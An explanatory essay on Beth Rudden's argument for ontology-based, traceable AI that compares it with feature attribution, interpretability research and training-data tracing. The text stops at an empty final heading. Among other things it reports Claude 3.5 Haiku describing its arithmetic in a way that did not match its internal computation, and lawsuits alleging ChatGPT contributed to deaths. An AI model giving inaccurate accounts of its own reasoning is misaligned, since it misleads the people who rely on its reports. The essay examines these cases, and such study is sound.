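# Beth Rudden's case for ontology-based explainable AI

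## Beth Rudden and the ideas her argument uses

Beth Rudden is a technology executive and writer who works on explainable AI, which means building AI systems whose answers people can check and understand. She spent much of her career at IBM and founded the company Bast AI in 2022. Her central claim is that an AI system should take the content of its answers from documents a reader can trace and from an ontology, an explicit map of the things in a field and how they relate. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, would then put the answers into words.

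### Career and interests

Rudden came to computing from the humanities. She has a classics degree from Florida State University and a master's in anthropology from the University of Denver, according to the biography at the end of Rasmus's interview *Beth Rudden, CEO & Chair of Bast.ai, on Ontology-Driven, Agentic AI* (2026). In *Explainable AI that is accessible for all humans*, a March 2023 episode of the Practical AI podcast, she described working as an archaeologist in the late 1990s, after studying Greek and Latin and spending some time in Italy. She sees a direct link between this background and her later work, because students of Latin learn to strip the endings from words to find the stem, and programs that prepare text for analysis do much the same. Around 2015, as she tells it, many in the field turned to statistical models running on graphics processors and forgot about the older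 work on meaning, while she continued with it.

At IBM, where she became a Distinguished Engineer, Rudden helped set up a certification for data scientists. Candidates had to submit real projects and show how they had turned a business problem into a testable hypothesis. In 2018 the company made her chief data officer of its managed services division, a $34 billion business, and asked her for a data governance standard, meaning rules for how staff handle data. In her Enterprise AI World column, *Moving From Adoption to Adaptation for Explainable AI*, she writes that she looked for employees who were already uneasy about models nobody could explain, instead of issuing a mandate. She gave them outside speakers, working sessions and a heavily moderated Slack channel. This grew into IBM's Trustworthy AI Center of Excellence, which she calls the largest anywhere, but she gives no figures for the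 comparison.

In one of her teaching exercises from those years, data scientists used passenger records to predict who would survive the sinking of the Titanic, and designers turned the predictions into boarding tickets showing whether the holder could expect a place in a lifeboat. She wanted people to see that a model trained on such records reflects the class hierarchy of 1912. In 2023 she said that a person in steerage would never have got a place in a lifeboat, but on And We Feel Fine, a podcast she co-hosts, she said that many women and children from steerage did, which is closer to the historical record.

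Rudden published *AI for the Rest of Us* in 2023 with Phaedra Boinodiris, who leads IBM Consulting's work on trustworthy AI. The book argues that useful AI does not need massive datasets or supercomputers, and its tenth chapter presents ontologies as a logical foundation for AI. Their 2025 retrospective, *AI for the Rest of Us: two years later*, calls ontologies the antidote to AI's opacity. It also argues that once people can see how a system works, they can hold the company behind it responsible.

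Through Bast AI, Rudden sells organisations the kind of ontology-based system she recommends, and in the 2023 interview she said she was looking for investors. Enterprise AI World, which publishes her columns, is also the name of a trade conference, and its 2025 notice *The Call for Speakers is Now Closed* names her as that year's programme host. Her *Biographical Information* page at Enterprise AI World still describes her as programme chair, but the conference's *Meet Our Speakers* page lists Jane Dysart and Brian Pichman as the chairs for 2026. She was scheduled to speak that November in a session called "Explainability Is Infrastructure, Not a Feature", and the *Conference Program* also lists a talk by Daniel Rasmus, the analyst who had interviewed her in May. None of this counts against her reasoning, but it does mean that most accounts of her work come from her or from friendly hosts,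 so her figures for her own products need independent support.

### The toy shop

Rudden's best illustration is a toy shop whose owner has an assistant built on an ontology of the stock. She told Practical AI that the assistant can describe any toy in the shop and will say so when a customer asks about one the shop does not have, whereas ChatGPT would describe a toy that does not exist. She did not take the example further, but a few invented facts are enough to show what her terms mean.

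ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that is trained on a large amount of text and generates new text by prediction. Used on its own, the model has no access to a stock list, so if a customer asks about an oak train, it generates a description that fits the patterns in its training text but may not match anything in stock. It is also a black-box model, meaning that people cannot trace how it gets from input to output by inspecting it. Even an engineer with full access to the billions of numbers inside it could not tell from them why it described the train as red.

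The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the shop's documents for passages that seem relevant to the question and gives them to the language model to answer from. The model then has the right page of the catalogue, but the page is still prose, and the model has to infer what follows from it.

Rudden's approach goes further and breaks the documents into separate facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object:

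| Subject | Relation | Object | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Train | is a | wooden train | Supplier catalogue, page 14, paragraph 2 |
| Oak Train | has minimum age | 3 years | Maker's safety sheet, page 2, paragraph 1 |
| Oak Train | has maker | Larch & Sons | Supplier catalogue, page 14, paragraph 3 |
| Larch & Sons | has workshop in | Leeds | Supplier catalogue, page 1, paragraph 4 |

The rows are linked because Larch & Sons is the object of one and the subject of another. A knowledge graph is a store of particular facts linked in this way.

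The ontology is more general than the facts and does not mention the Oak Train. It defines what kinds of things there are and which relations can hold between them: every wooden train is a toy vehicle, every toy vehicle is a toy, "has maker" links a toy to a manufacturer, and "has minimum age" links a toy to a number of years. Suppose a customer asks for a toy vehicle for a four-year-old. No row in the table contains the words "toy vehicle", but a program can still find the Oak Train through steps that anyone can check: the Oak Train is a wooden train, every wooden train is a toy vehicle, and four is above its minimum age of three.

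This matches ordinary usage in computer science. Latent Space's *Ontologies Are So Back* explains that an ontology describes classes, properties and relations. Rudden uses the word more loosely. She told Practical AI that ontology studies how a person sees the world through the words they choose. On And We Feel Fine, she also called an ontology a formal knowledge graph, which blurs the distinction between an ontology and the facts it organizes.

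The technique is much older than her company. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* dates the first standard for describing web resources as a graph to 1998–1999, and the core standards for formal ontologies to 2004. These include OWL, the language Rudden says she uses. According to the same paper, this kind of software now runs personal knowledge graphs on every Samsung Galaxy S25 phone. People who build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) have also become more interested in ontologies. Latent Space reports that a talk by computer scientist Frank Coyle, who wants to use them as "logical guardrails" for agents, was among the most watched from a recent engineering conference.

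In the toy-shop example, the ontology alone cannot establish that a toy is not in stock, though this sounds like the easiest part. OWL treats a missing fact as unknown, not as false, so if no row mentions a plastic rocket, the shop may still have one. To say "we do not stock it", the system needs a further rule that the stock list is complete. That rule is reasonable for a shop with a good till system, but it would be riskier for a hospital to apply it to a folder of clinical guidelines.

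Someone also has to decide what goes into an ontology. The buyer may sort toys by supplier, while the person responsible for safety sorts them by age and material. In *Your data isn’t exhaust. It’s a belonging*, written after a conversation with Rudden, Johnson points out that executives and frontline workers often hold competing ontologies of the same organisation, and that making one of them formal is a political choice. In 2026 Rudden answered that an organisation should keep many ontologies, one for each knowledge base.

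The last column of the table is provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. Rudden told Practical AI that her system stores the paragraph and page for each item it takes from a book. In her later column for Enterprise AI World, *The Explainable AI Imperative*, she also asks for a record of who wrote the source, when it appeared, which authority endorsed it and how it was validated. Provenance does not make a fact true. If the safety sheet has a misprint, the assistant will repeat it, but it will also give the correct page number, so the owner knows where to look.

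### Three things people call an explanation

Suppose a customer asks whether the Oak Train is suitable for a two-year-old, and the assistant says no, because the maker recommends it from age three. If the customer asks for an explanation, the shop could offer three quite different things.

The system could give a source record, which lists the documents or facts an answer was drawn from, such as page 2 of the safety sheet. It could give a process record, such as a log showing that it searched for the Oak Train, fetched its minimum age, compared that with the age the customer gave and passed the result to a language model for wording. Or it could give a causal explanation, which would try to establish what made it answer no rather than yes.

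To be faithful, an explanation or citation must reflect what produced the output, not merely fit it. One way to test this is to change the age on the safety sheet from three to one and ask the question again. If the answer becomes yes, it depended on the sheet. If the answer is still no, something else produced it. For example, the language model may have learned from its training text that wooden trains have small parts. In that case the original citation was accurate, since the sheet listed the age as three, but it was not faithful.

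How well a process record works as a causal explanation depends on which component makes the decision. If ordinary code compares two with three and fills in a fixed sentence, the log is a nearly complete causal explanation. If a language model generates the reply from the safety sheet, the log shows the model's input and output but not how the model got from one to the other. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, are trying to explain that step.

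Rudden does not draw these distinctions, but a story she told Rasmus shows why they matter. In it, an internal auditor has a letter from a lawyer asking why an AI system rejected a vendor's application. Her colleagues can produce only a confidence score and a feature importance plot, which charts how heavily each input weighed in the model's output. The auditor tells them this is only a description of an answer.

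The auditor is right to be dissatisfied. The chart is a rough attempt at a causal explanation, and it includes no document or rule that the vendor could dispute. Rudden's remedy is to keep better records of sources and processes. Those records would settle the matter if the application was rejected under a written purchasing rule. But if a black-box model rejected it, they would show what input the model had at the time, and the lawyer could reasonably ask the same question again.

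### From chat assistants to audit records

In 2023 Rudden talked mostly about conversational AI. Bast AI takes its name from an Egyptian cat goddess, and it called its assistants CATs, for "conversational AI technology". A customer supplied a book or documents, the software extracted the facts, and the assistant showed where each answer came from. Her examples were personal as often as commercial. In one, she imagined people talking with a grandfather through his journals. She also said the ontology part of the technology could run on something like the first iPhone. The benefit she stressed was trust, and she said people behave differently with a system when they know where its data comes from.

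In her later columns, Rudden turns to the curation of sources. In her Enterprise AI World column on the subject, she faults the makers of language models for training on the raw internet when they could have chosen peer-reviewed journals or the holdings of the Library of Congress, and she asks companies to treat librarians as stewards of knowledge. This greatly expands her demand for provenance. Tracing an answer to particular documents in a language model's training data is far harder than recording which page of the safety sheet gave the Oak Train's minimum age, and she asks for both without distinguishing them.

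In 2025 Rudden published her written testimony for a Colorado AI bill, HB25-1212, and a statement supporting New York's RAISE Act, which concerns the safety of the most advanced models. Both appeared in her newsletter, *Beth's Substack*, which had reached 100 subscribers that June. A post from the same month describes Bast AI's product as "explainable neuro symbolic intelligence". Neurosymbolic AI is the established name for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic, so the label places her in an existing line of research.

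By 2026 the single assistant had become a set of small agents, one to greet the user, one to answer from the knowledge base and another to end the conversation, each with a fixed scope and its own checks. She was speaking to companies that expect to be questioned, and she told Rasmus that an AI system should save a version of every source document, ontology, retrieval and step, much as financial systems do with transactions. In *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, Sadalage (2026), a data engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, also asks for an auditable trace of how data enters decisions.

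Rudden's most recent argument, in the August 2026 article *AI Deployment That Survives the Next Decade*, draws on court cases. She cites a federal court's order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times, and wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies. She expects hospitals, banks and universities to face similar demands, and to have to show the basis for a specific decision about a specific person.

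Rudden has become more cautious about what a machine can report about itself. In 2023 she hoped that AI would explain how it works, perhaps by drawing its own architecture diagrams. Her company's logs now list operations such as retrieving, comparing and ranking, without using the words "reasoning" or "thinking".

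## What Rudden objects to and what she would build

Most of Rudden's objections to language models concern missing records. The companies that trained the models kept too few records of what went into them, so nobody can say what a given answer is based on, and she thinks telling a model to be careful cannot fix this. She designed her own system to keep that record from the first scanned page to the final sentence.

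### What went into the models

In her column on curation for Enterprise AI World, Rudden lists what users cannot learn from a language model: which sources informed an answer, whether those sources were authoritative, how recent they were, and what misinformation came in with them. She asks readers to imagine a medical AI trained on comments from WebMD, a health website, instead of clinical guidelines. A doctor could not judge its treatment suggestions by their source, because training blends good and bad text into the same set of numbers. She also worries about the age of sources, since medical advice from 1950 may interest a historian but could harm someone if a clinician followed it.

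She also objects that developers took the text without asking. On Practical AI she joked that she had spent at least ten years thinking it was her job to lie to search engines, and asked how good data gathered that way could be. She has since put the objection more strongly. Johnson reports that a museum curator in Vancouver told her the museum treats its Indigenous collections as belongings, not artifacts, so it needs the consent of the communities they came from and a continuing relationship with them. Rudden now says the same of data, and wants developers to pay the people it comes from. In The Human Layer's podcast episode *Beyond AI's Blackbox*, she gave a Māori language model as an example. Māori developers built it on their own servers, with elders helping to choose the material, and they decide who may use it. She would like every public library to have a model of its local language,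 with librarians deciding what goes in.

On the same podcast she said that the engineers behind today's models "could have chosen the Library of Congress" but chose Reddit. She is partly right. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 60% filtered web crawl, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, 16% books from two collections, and 3% Wikipedia. Developers have since become more secretive, but court records show that they still wanted books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had bought and scanned millions of printed books and had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. So developers did use edited and published sources, mixed with text from the open web. This weakens Rudden's complaint about quality but strengthens her complaint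 about consent, since many of the best sources were used without their owners' agreement.

Two projects from 2025 partly show whether they could have done without the rest. Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues, in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including more than 130,000 books from the Library of Congress. They trained two small models of equal size on it, one on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion. The models did about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which were trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text, but were well behind newer models trained on many times more. Cargnelutti and colleagues, in *Institutional Books 1.0*, released nearly a million public-domain volumes from Harvard's library. These come to 242 billion tokens, about an eighth of the longer Common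 Pile training run.

Rudden is therefore right that a usable model can come from text with a clean record, though nobody has yet built one this way without making it less capable. But most public domain books are old, so a developer who relied on them for medicine would get much of the outdated advice she warns about. Better training text also wouldn't let readers trace an answer to its source, because a model trained only on licensed books blends them as thoroughly as one trained on Reddit. This is the best reason for her decision to keep the content of answers outside the model.

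### Wishes and controls

Rudden told Rasmus about a well-known investor who had shared a set of chatbot instructions with millions of followers. The instructions told the chatbot to behave as a world-class expert, never hallucinate and make nothing up. She calls such lines "wishes, not controls". A model that hallucinates, meaning that it states something false or invented as fact, often cannot detect the error, so telling it to stop does little. She compares companies that keep adding such orders to builders who install smoke detectors but no fire-rated walls. In her view, the structure around the model governs its answers by setting which data it may use and which ontology defines the terms.

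The obvious reply to Rudden is that developers do not rely on instructions alone. They can also train a model further, which, unlike a prompt, alters the numbers inside it and can change how it behaves without any instruction. Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic, told a workshop in New York in October 2026 that developers should delete lines such as "check your work carefully" from their prompts, according to the transcript in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 工程师：别再用老办法写提示词了，它正在拖累你的Claude* (2026). He agrees with Rudden that these lines are useless, but for a reason she would not give. He says the newest models already check their own work, so the old reminders only add to the cost.

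It is less clear how far training can be trusted. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and found that the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This effect is surprisingly wide, because giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. But training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on that test without improving their results in separate audits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

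None of this work measured invented facts, so it bears on Rudden's claim only indirectly. It does show that she goes too far if she means that only outside structure can change what a model does. Her narrower point still holds, because a company can check a list of permitted documents but cannot tell from a model's good behaviour in one setting how it will behave in the next. But her own system also needs to instruct the language model to keep to the passage it is given to put into words, and by her standard that instruction is also a wish.

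### Decisions that someone will have to defend

Rudden describes an auditor who has to answer a rejected vendor's lawyer with only a confidence score and a chart. The scene is an illustration rather than a documented case. She says it "keeps replaying" but names no company. Instead of the score and chart, she would presumably want the auditor to have a file showing how the system reached its decision. Suppose the company requires its vendors to carry $2 million of liability insurance. The file would contain the version of that rule in force on the day of the decision, the page of the application that put the vendor's cover at $1 million, and the step that compared the two. The lawyer could then dispute the decision, perhaps by showing that the system had read last year's certificate.

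She argues that courts have already begun to ask for such files. Her August 2026 article starts with the copyright suit that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. Wang (2025) explained in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* that she had earlier refused the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" and had asked whether OpenAI could set some of the data apart. Rudden presents the duty to save the logs as a sign of things to come, but she leaves out that it had ended almost a year before her article appeared. TechRound reported that OpenAI no longer had to save new logs after 26 September 2025. The company must still keep what it had already set aside, according to a law firm's summary, Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI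 Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

The order to hand over 20 million conversations stood. OpenAI had offered to search for and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers, but in January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's refusal of that offer, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the publishers wanted to see how people use ChatGPT to create text that they say infringes their copyright. They were asking what the system had written, not why. OpenAI could comply without an ontology because, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes, it keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business.

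Her second group of cases is about deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, and a Connecticut family alleges that it fed the delusions of a man who killed his 83-year-old mother. Rudden told Rasmus in May 2026 that families were in court asking for the basis of a specific decision about a specific person. This is a stretch, because the Raines' complaint is mainly that OpenAI sold a dangerous product without adequate warnings, and it quotes the conversations at length, so the family had a record of what the chatbot had told their son. Her details also changed between May and August. In May she counted at least ten active lawsuits "involving minors", while in the August article she counted ten involving six adults and four minors. In May she also listed the case of fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III among those still in court, and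 in August she wrote that Character.AI had settled it.

Her example of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings fits better, though she gives it only a sentence. She told Rasmus that more than 600 cases were on record, implicating 128 lawyers. A lawyer whose software linked each citation to a stored copy of the judgment would find out at once if there was no judgment to open. As for the hospitals and banks she expects to be next, the cases above show that courts will demand the records a company has, but not that they will require it to have built a system that produces reasons. Whether courts will require that depends more on the laws about automated decisions than on these lawsuits.

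### From a book to an answer

Rudden's clearest account of how her software works is her answer to a question from Daniel Whitenack, a co-host of Practical AI. He was reading *The Cuckoo's Egg*, Clifford Stoll's 1989 memoir of tracking a hacker through the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. He asked what would happen if he gave the book to her system and then asked it whether Stoll had contacted the CIA or the NSA.

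The software would first split the book into pages. De Figueiredo's February 2026 post *Bast AI Use Case* describes this step for an assistant that Bast AI built for military medics from a pararescue handbook. The post is a friendly account, published on the blog of DVC, a tool for tracking versions of data, and based on a talk by Rudden and her chief technology officer, Thanh Lam. The software saves each page twice, as text and as a picture. The picture lets a medic check the answer against the printed page, which is useful when a table has lost its layout in the conversion to plain text. It also allows the evidence to be stored with the assistant, which has to work with little or no internet connection.

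Next the software picks out the entities (the people, organisations and other things the text is about) and places them in a hierarchy of concepts. Stoll would go under people and the CIA under government agencies, each with its page and paragraph. Rudden said the software can do this with or without human supervision. De Figueiredo reports that experts check the links by hand for medical procedures and other high-risk guidance.

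The system has to match the words in each question to those entities. This is simple for "CIA", but people often don't know the term used in a document. Johnson gives an example from Rudden's work in health care: a caregiver asks why her husband is "acting weird" after his accident, but the term in the clinical record is "behavioral dysregulation". Nothing in the record connects the two phrases. Rudden therefore collects the questions people ask, which she calls interaction data, and uses them to extend the ontology.

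If the answer is already in its store, the system returns the stored text. If the user wants something freer, it sends the relevant entities and a prompt to a language model, which writes the reply. Rudden wants this division of labour in general: "just have the black box algorithm do the generating". De Figueiredo describes the same split in the medics' assistant, which gives an identical answer every time to a question about a procedure and uses the language model for variation elsewhere.

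For Whitenack's question, Rudden chose the first route. She said the answer was the CIA and not the NSA, and that the system would know this "with 100% certainty". In fact Stoll contacted both agencies. The slip is no evidence against her product, because she was improvising and no software had processed the book, but it shows that the certainty would apply only to the system's stored answer, "the CIA". If the extraction step had missed the chapters about the NSA, the system would give the same wrong answer every time, with a correct reference to a page on which Stoll talks to the CIA. A reader who checked that page would not discover the error.

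The same distinction applies to her statement on The Human Layer that the deterministic part of her system has "no hallucinations". Deterministic means that the same question always produces the same answer. A program that only returns stored text cannot make up a new sentence while it answers, which helps a medic who needs the exact wording of a protocol. It can still return the wrong passage, or a passage that someone stored wrongly. A story Rudden told on the same podcast shows how even a system that traced every record to the right source could return an error. Her daughter wrote on a form at a walk-in clinic that she was generally anxious and that her knee hurt, and her medical record now lists generalised anxiety and a broken knee.

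If the system finds no match, it sends the question elsewhere or replies that it is out of scope, rather than passing it straight to the language model. It also raises a flag that a knowledge manager can assign to someone and resolve. Rudden regards these flags as among the software's most valuable outputs, because they show people where the ontology is incomplete. The *Cuckoo's Egg* example suggests, though, that a question may not raise a flag if it matches only some of what it should.

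Finally, the system saves the versions that Rudden asks for, including versions of the page images and the search index. If an assistant's advice changes between March and April, staff can find out whether someone edited the ontology or replaced the handbook. De Figueiredo says the hard part is getting people to save versions. Lam advises teams to save their changes often and describe what they changed, because otherwise their copies diverge and someone has to resolve the conflicts later.

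### Several agents and several ontologies

The agents that Rudden described to Rasmus in 2026 divide this process into smaller jobs. The agent that answers from the knowledge base shows the exact text of the passages it used. If it finds none, it passes the question to the next agent in a fixed order, which may search the web or tell the user that the topic is out of scope. Because each agent has a controlled input and output, an engineer can see which one went wrong more easily than when one large model decides everything. Rudden also thinks companies should run evaluation tools such as RAGAS continuously, not only before launch. RAGAS scores, among other things, whether the retrieved passages support the answer.

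Each knowledge base has its own ontology in this design. A hospital's pharmacologists and billing staff both deal with drugs, but the pharmacologists need to know about interactions and the billing staff need to know what an insurer will pay for. Rudden's most detailed example comes from a nursing course with a high dropout rate. The syllabus was organized by date and the textbook by topic, and neither helped students revising for a particular exam. Her team built an ontology that linked topics to weeks and weeks to exams, so a student who asked for practice questions for the third exam got material only from the weeks it covered. She reports good results, but the design is interesting regardless, because a search for text similar to "exam three" would probably have missed that material.

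She also sees a commercial reason to keep the ontologies separate from the model. "Models are rented", she told Rasmus, whereas a company owns its ontologies and can use them with a better or cheaper model when one appears.

Rudden says that organisations can combine and swap ontologies, but she does not say how they should settle conflicts between them. Rasmus asked her about AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's proposal to have a language model maintain a wiki of notes as its knowledge base. She liked the idea but objected that a wiki will keep conflicting ways of organising a subject side by side without reconciling them. A library of separate ontologies could have the same problem. If the pharmacologists and the billing staff define "course of treatment" differently, somebody has to decide which definition applies to a patient's question.

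### The parts that remain black boxes

Rudden claims to have confined the black-box models in her system to the wording, not to have removed them. The descriptions of the system suggest they have a larger role. She told Practical AI that a question passes through about fifty models, depending on how one counts, and that each produces a score. She did not say how many of these models a person could understand by inspecting them. For any that are neural networks, a log would record the scores but not the reasons for them.

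Search is another such part. Bast AI stores its passages in what De Figueiredo calls a vector database, which represents each passage as a long list of numbers and finds the ones closest to the question. Rudden criticises ordinary retrieval for working this way, because a passage can be close in meaning to a question and still be irrelevant to it. Her criticism would apply much less to Bast AI if the ontology narrows the search before it starts, which it may do, but neither she nor De Figueiredo explains how the two work together. Checking can also involve a black box, since RAGAS normally uses a language model to judge whether an answer follows from its sources.

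The language model's wording can also change the content. Suppose a handbook says to give a drug only if the patient's blood pressure is above a certain level, and the model leaves out the condition to shorten the sentence. The advice would be dangerous even though the citation was correct. In Enterprise AI World's *Why Data Products Break the Binary*, Rudden writes that Bast AI's systems explicitly flag every extrapolation beyond the data, but she does not say how they detect one, and a missing condition is not obviously an extrapolation. The medics' assistant avoids the problem for procedures by returning fixed text. For everything the language model writes, the safeguard is the page image, which works only if the medic has time to look at it.

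## Other ways to make AI decisions understandable

Suppose a vendor applies for a permanent place on a company's list of suppliers. Its insurance is in order, but it delivered late four times in its trial year, and the purchasing policy allows only two late deliveries. The company turns it down, and the vendor asks why. The reply depends on how the company made the decision:

| What made the decision | What the vendor receives |
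|---|---|
| A black-box model | Average approval score 0.70; late deliveries −0.35; new supplier −0.20; insurance +0.05; your score 0.20 |
| A points scorecard | Start with 5 points; four late deliveries −4; new supplier −1; insurance +1; your total 1; pass mark 3 |
| A rule that ran as code | Late deliveries 4; limit 2 (Purchasing Policy, clause 4.2); rejected |
| A language model | "We declined your application because clause 4.2 allows two late deliveries and you had four." |

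The language model's reply is the easiest to read, but it gives the vendor the least information about how the company reached its decision.

### Dividing up a score

The numbers from the black-box model are a feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Rudden's auditor could do nothing with a chart of this kind, but the method works on almost any model without changing it, and it can expose a bad one. If the vendor's postcode had taken 0.30 off the score, the company would know that something was wrong.

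Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their attributions on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its players. Here the inputs are the players. The software reveals the facts about the vendor one at a time, fills in the rest with values from other vendors, and records how far each new fact moves the average score. The order matters, so it averages over all possible orders. The share of input *i* is:

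φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than *i*, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average score when the software has revealed only the facts in S. The fraction is the chance that exactly those facts come before *i* in a random order.

Suppose the late deliveries lower the score by 0.25 if the software has not yet revealed that the vendor is new, and by 0.45 if it has. Each case occurs in half of the possible orderings, so the late deliveries' share is the average, −0.35. Being new lowers the score by 0.10 if it is revealed before the late deliveries and by 0.30 if it is revealed after them, so its share is −0.20. Insurance adds 0.05 in any ordering. The shares always add up to the gap between the average score and this vendor's score, in this case a drop from 0.70 to 0.20.

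But the vendor cannot tell from −0.35 that the model penalizes new suppliers more heavily for the same lateness, which may be what it most wants to dispute. It also cannot tell whether two late deliveries would have been acceptable, because the figures compare it with the average applicant rather than one just inside the limit. If the company compared it only with other new suppliers, the shares would change even though the decision stayed the same. A feature attribution is therefore a partial causal explanation. It describes how the output responds to the inputs but leaves out the steps in between and any reason for them.

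People usually want a comparison when they ask why. Miller, in *Explainable AI Is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrates this with a table of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why something is a fly and not a beetle, you would mention its number of eyes, which differs, and not its legs, since both have six. The vendor likewise wants to know how it differs from a vendor that passed. Miller would go further and have the software show the buyer the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The buyer would decide, so there would be no machine decision to explain, though the vendor would still want reasons from the buyer.

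### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers want to find the steps that an attribution leaves out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit tracing to look for these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Single neurons in such a model often seem to do several unrelated jobs, so the team trained a second, more readable network to imitate much of the first one's calculation. Many of its 30 million components, called features, match a recognisable idea such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". For each prompt, the team graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others.

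The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed the corresponding activity in the original and watched the output. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but when they replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, it answered "Sacramento".

Their best-known example is the sum 36 + 59, which Haiku computed along parallel paths. One path estimated the answer at about 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schools teach. This does not match what the researchers found inside the model. They think this happens because a model learns to add in one way and learns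 to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text.

The language model's letter to the vendor could have the same fault. A competent buyer would cite clause 4.2, so a model that imitates competent buyers will tend to cite it too, even if something else caused the rejection. Circuit tracing might show that the model had reacted to the vendor's foreign address instead. The best argument for interpretability research is that none of the other methods in this section looks inside the model for that kind of evidence.

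The method has large limits, however. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those successes capture only a small part of what the model does. Their graphs also took as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, known as its attention, so they could not explain why it used one clause and ignored another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added attention to the graphs four months later, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Anthropic admitted, when introducing its research on tracing a model's thoughts, that its developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

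Two leading teams have since become less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Anthropic's researchers now use a tool called the J-lens to read the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version that finds the intermediate steps more reliably.

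Others are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons make sense on their own, even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers had concluded otherwise partly because they could hardly interpret the last layer of an early image model. Cammarata blames flaws in that model's design, and reports that 99–100% of the layer's neurons are easy to interpret once ordinary improvements remove those flaws. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also find neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, but their practical results are mixed. Neurons picked out harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

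So a company cannot yet count on giving a rejected vendor a full causal explanation of what a language model did, and it is unclear how much one would help the vendor. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, ask how knowing what makes neuron 2142 fire would help a student with homework. They judge an explanation by what its reader can do with it, such as contest a decision or change the next application. The vendor can do more with the knowledge that two fewer late deliveries would have changed the decision than with a graph of the model's features.

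### Tracing an answer to the training data

Rudden also wants to know which documents shaped a language model. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is the most direct attempt to show this. In seconds, it searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's OLMo models for passages that match the model's output word for word. Outsiders can check the matches because the institute, unlike most leading developers, publishes its training data.

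Suppose the letter to the vendor had also said that "repeated late delivery constitutes a material breach", and OLMoTrace found those words in a procurement manual. The match would have helped the vendor see that the phrase may not come from the company's own policy. But the manual may not have caused the model to write the sentence. The same point appears in thousands of contracts, and the model might have written the same words if its developers had left the manual out of the training data. Liu and colleagues themselves warn users not to treat the matches as causes or citations.

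Influence functions address the causal question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated how a model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Retraining the model for each example would cost far too much, so they used an approximation:

influence of z on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the sentence about material breach, and L(z) is the model's error on training example z. The symbol ∇ marks how each quantity changes as the numbers inside the model change, and H describes how the total training error curves around the current values of those numbers.

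In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents. In larger models, the most influential documents often shared the output's theme but not its wording, so a word-for-word search would miss them. The estimates are rough, though. Bae and colleagues (2022) showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that for neural networks, the estimates often differ from the actual effect of removing an example and retraining.

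Neither method supplies the provenance that Rudden wants for training data. OLMoTrace finds possible sources for an output but doesn't show whether they caused it, while influence functions estimate causes without producing a neat list of sources. The vendor may not need either method, since it disputes the company's policy rather than where the model learned about late deliveries.

### Models simple enough to read

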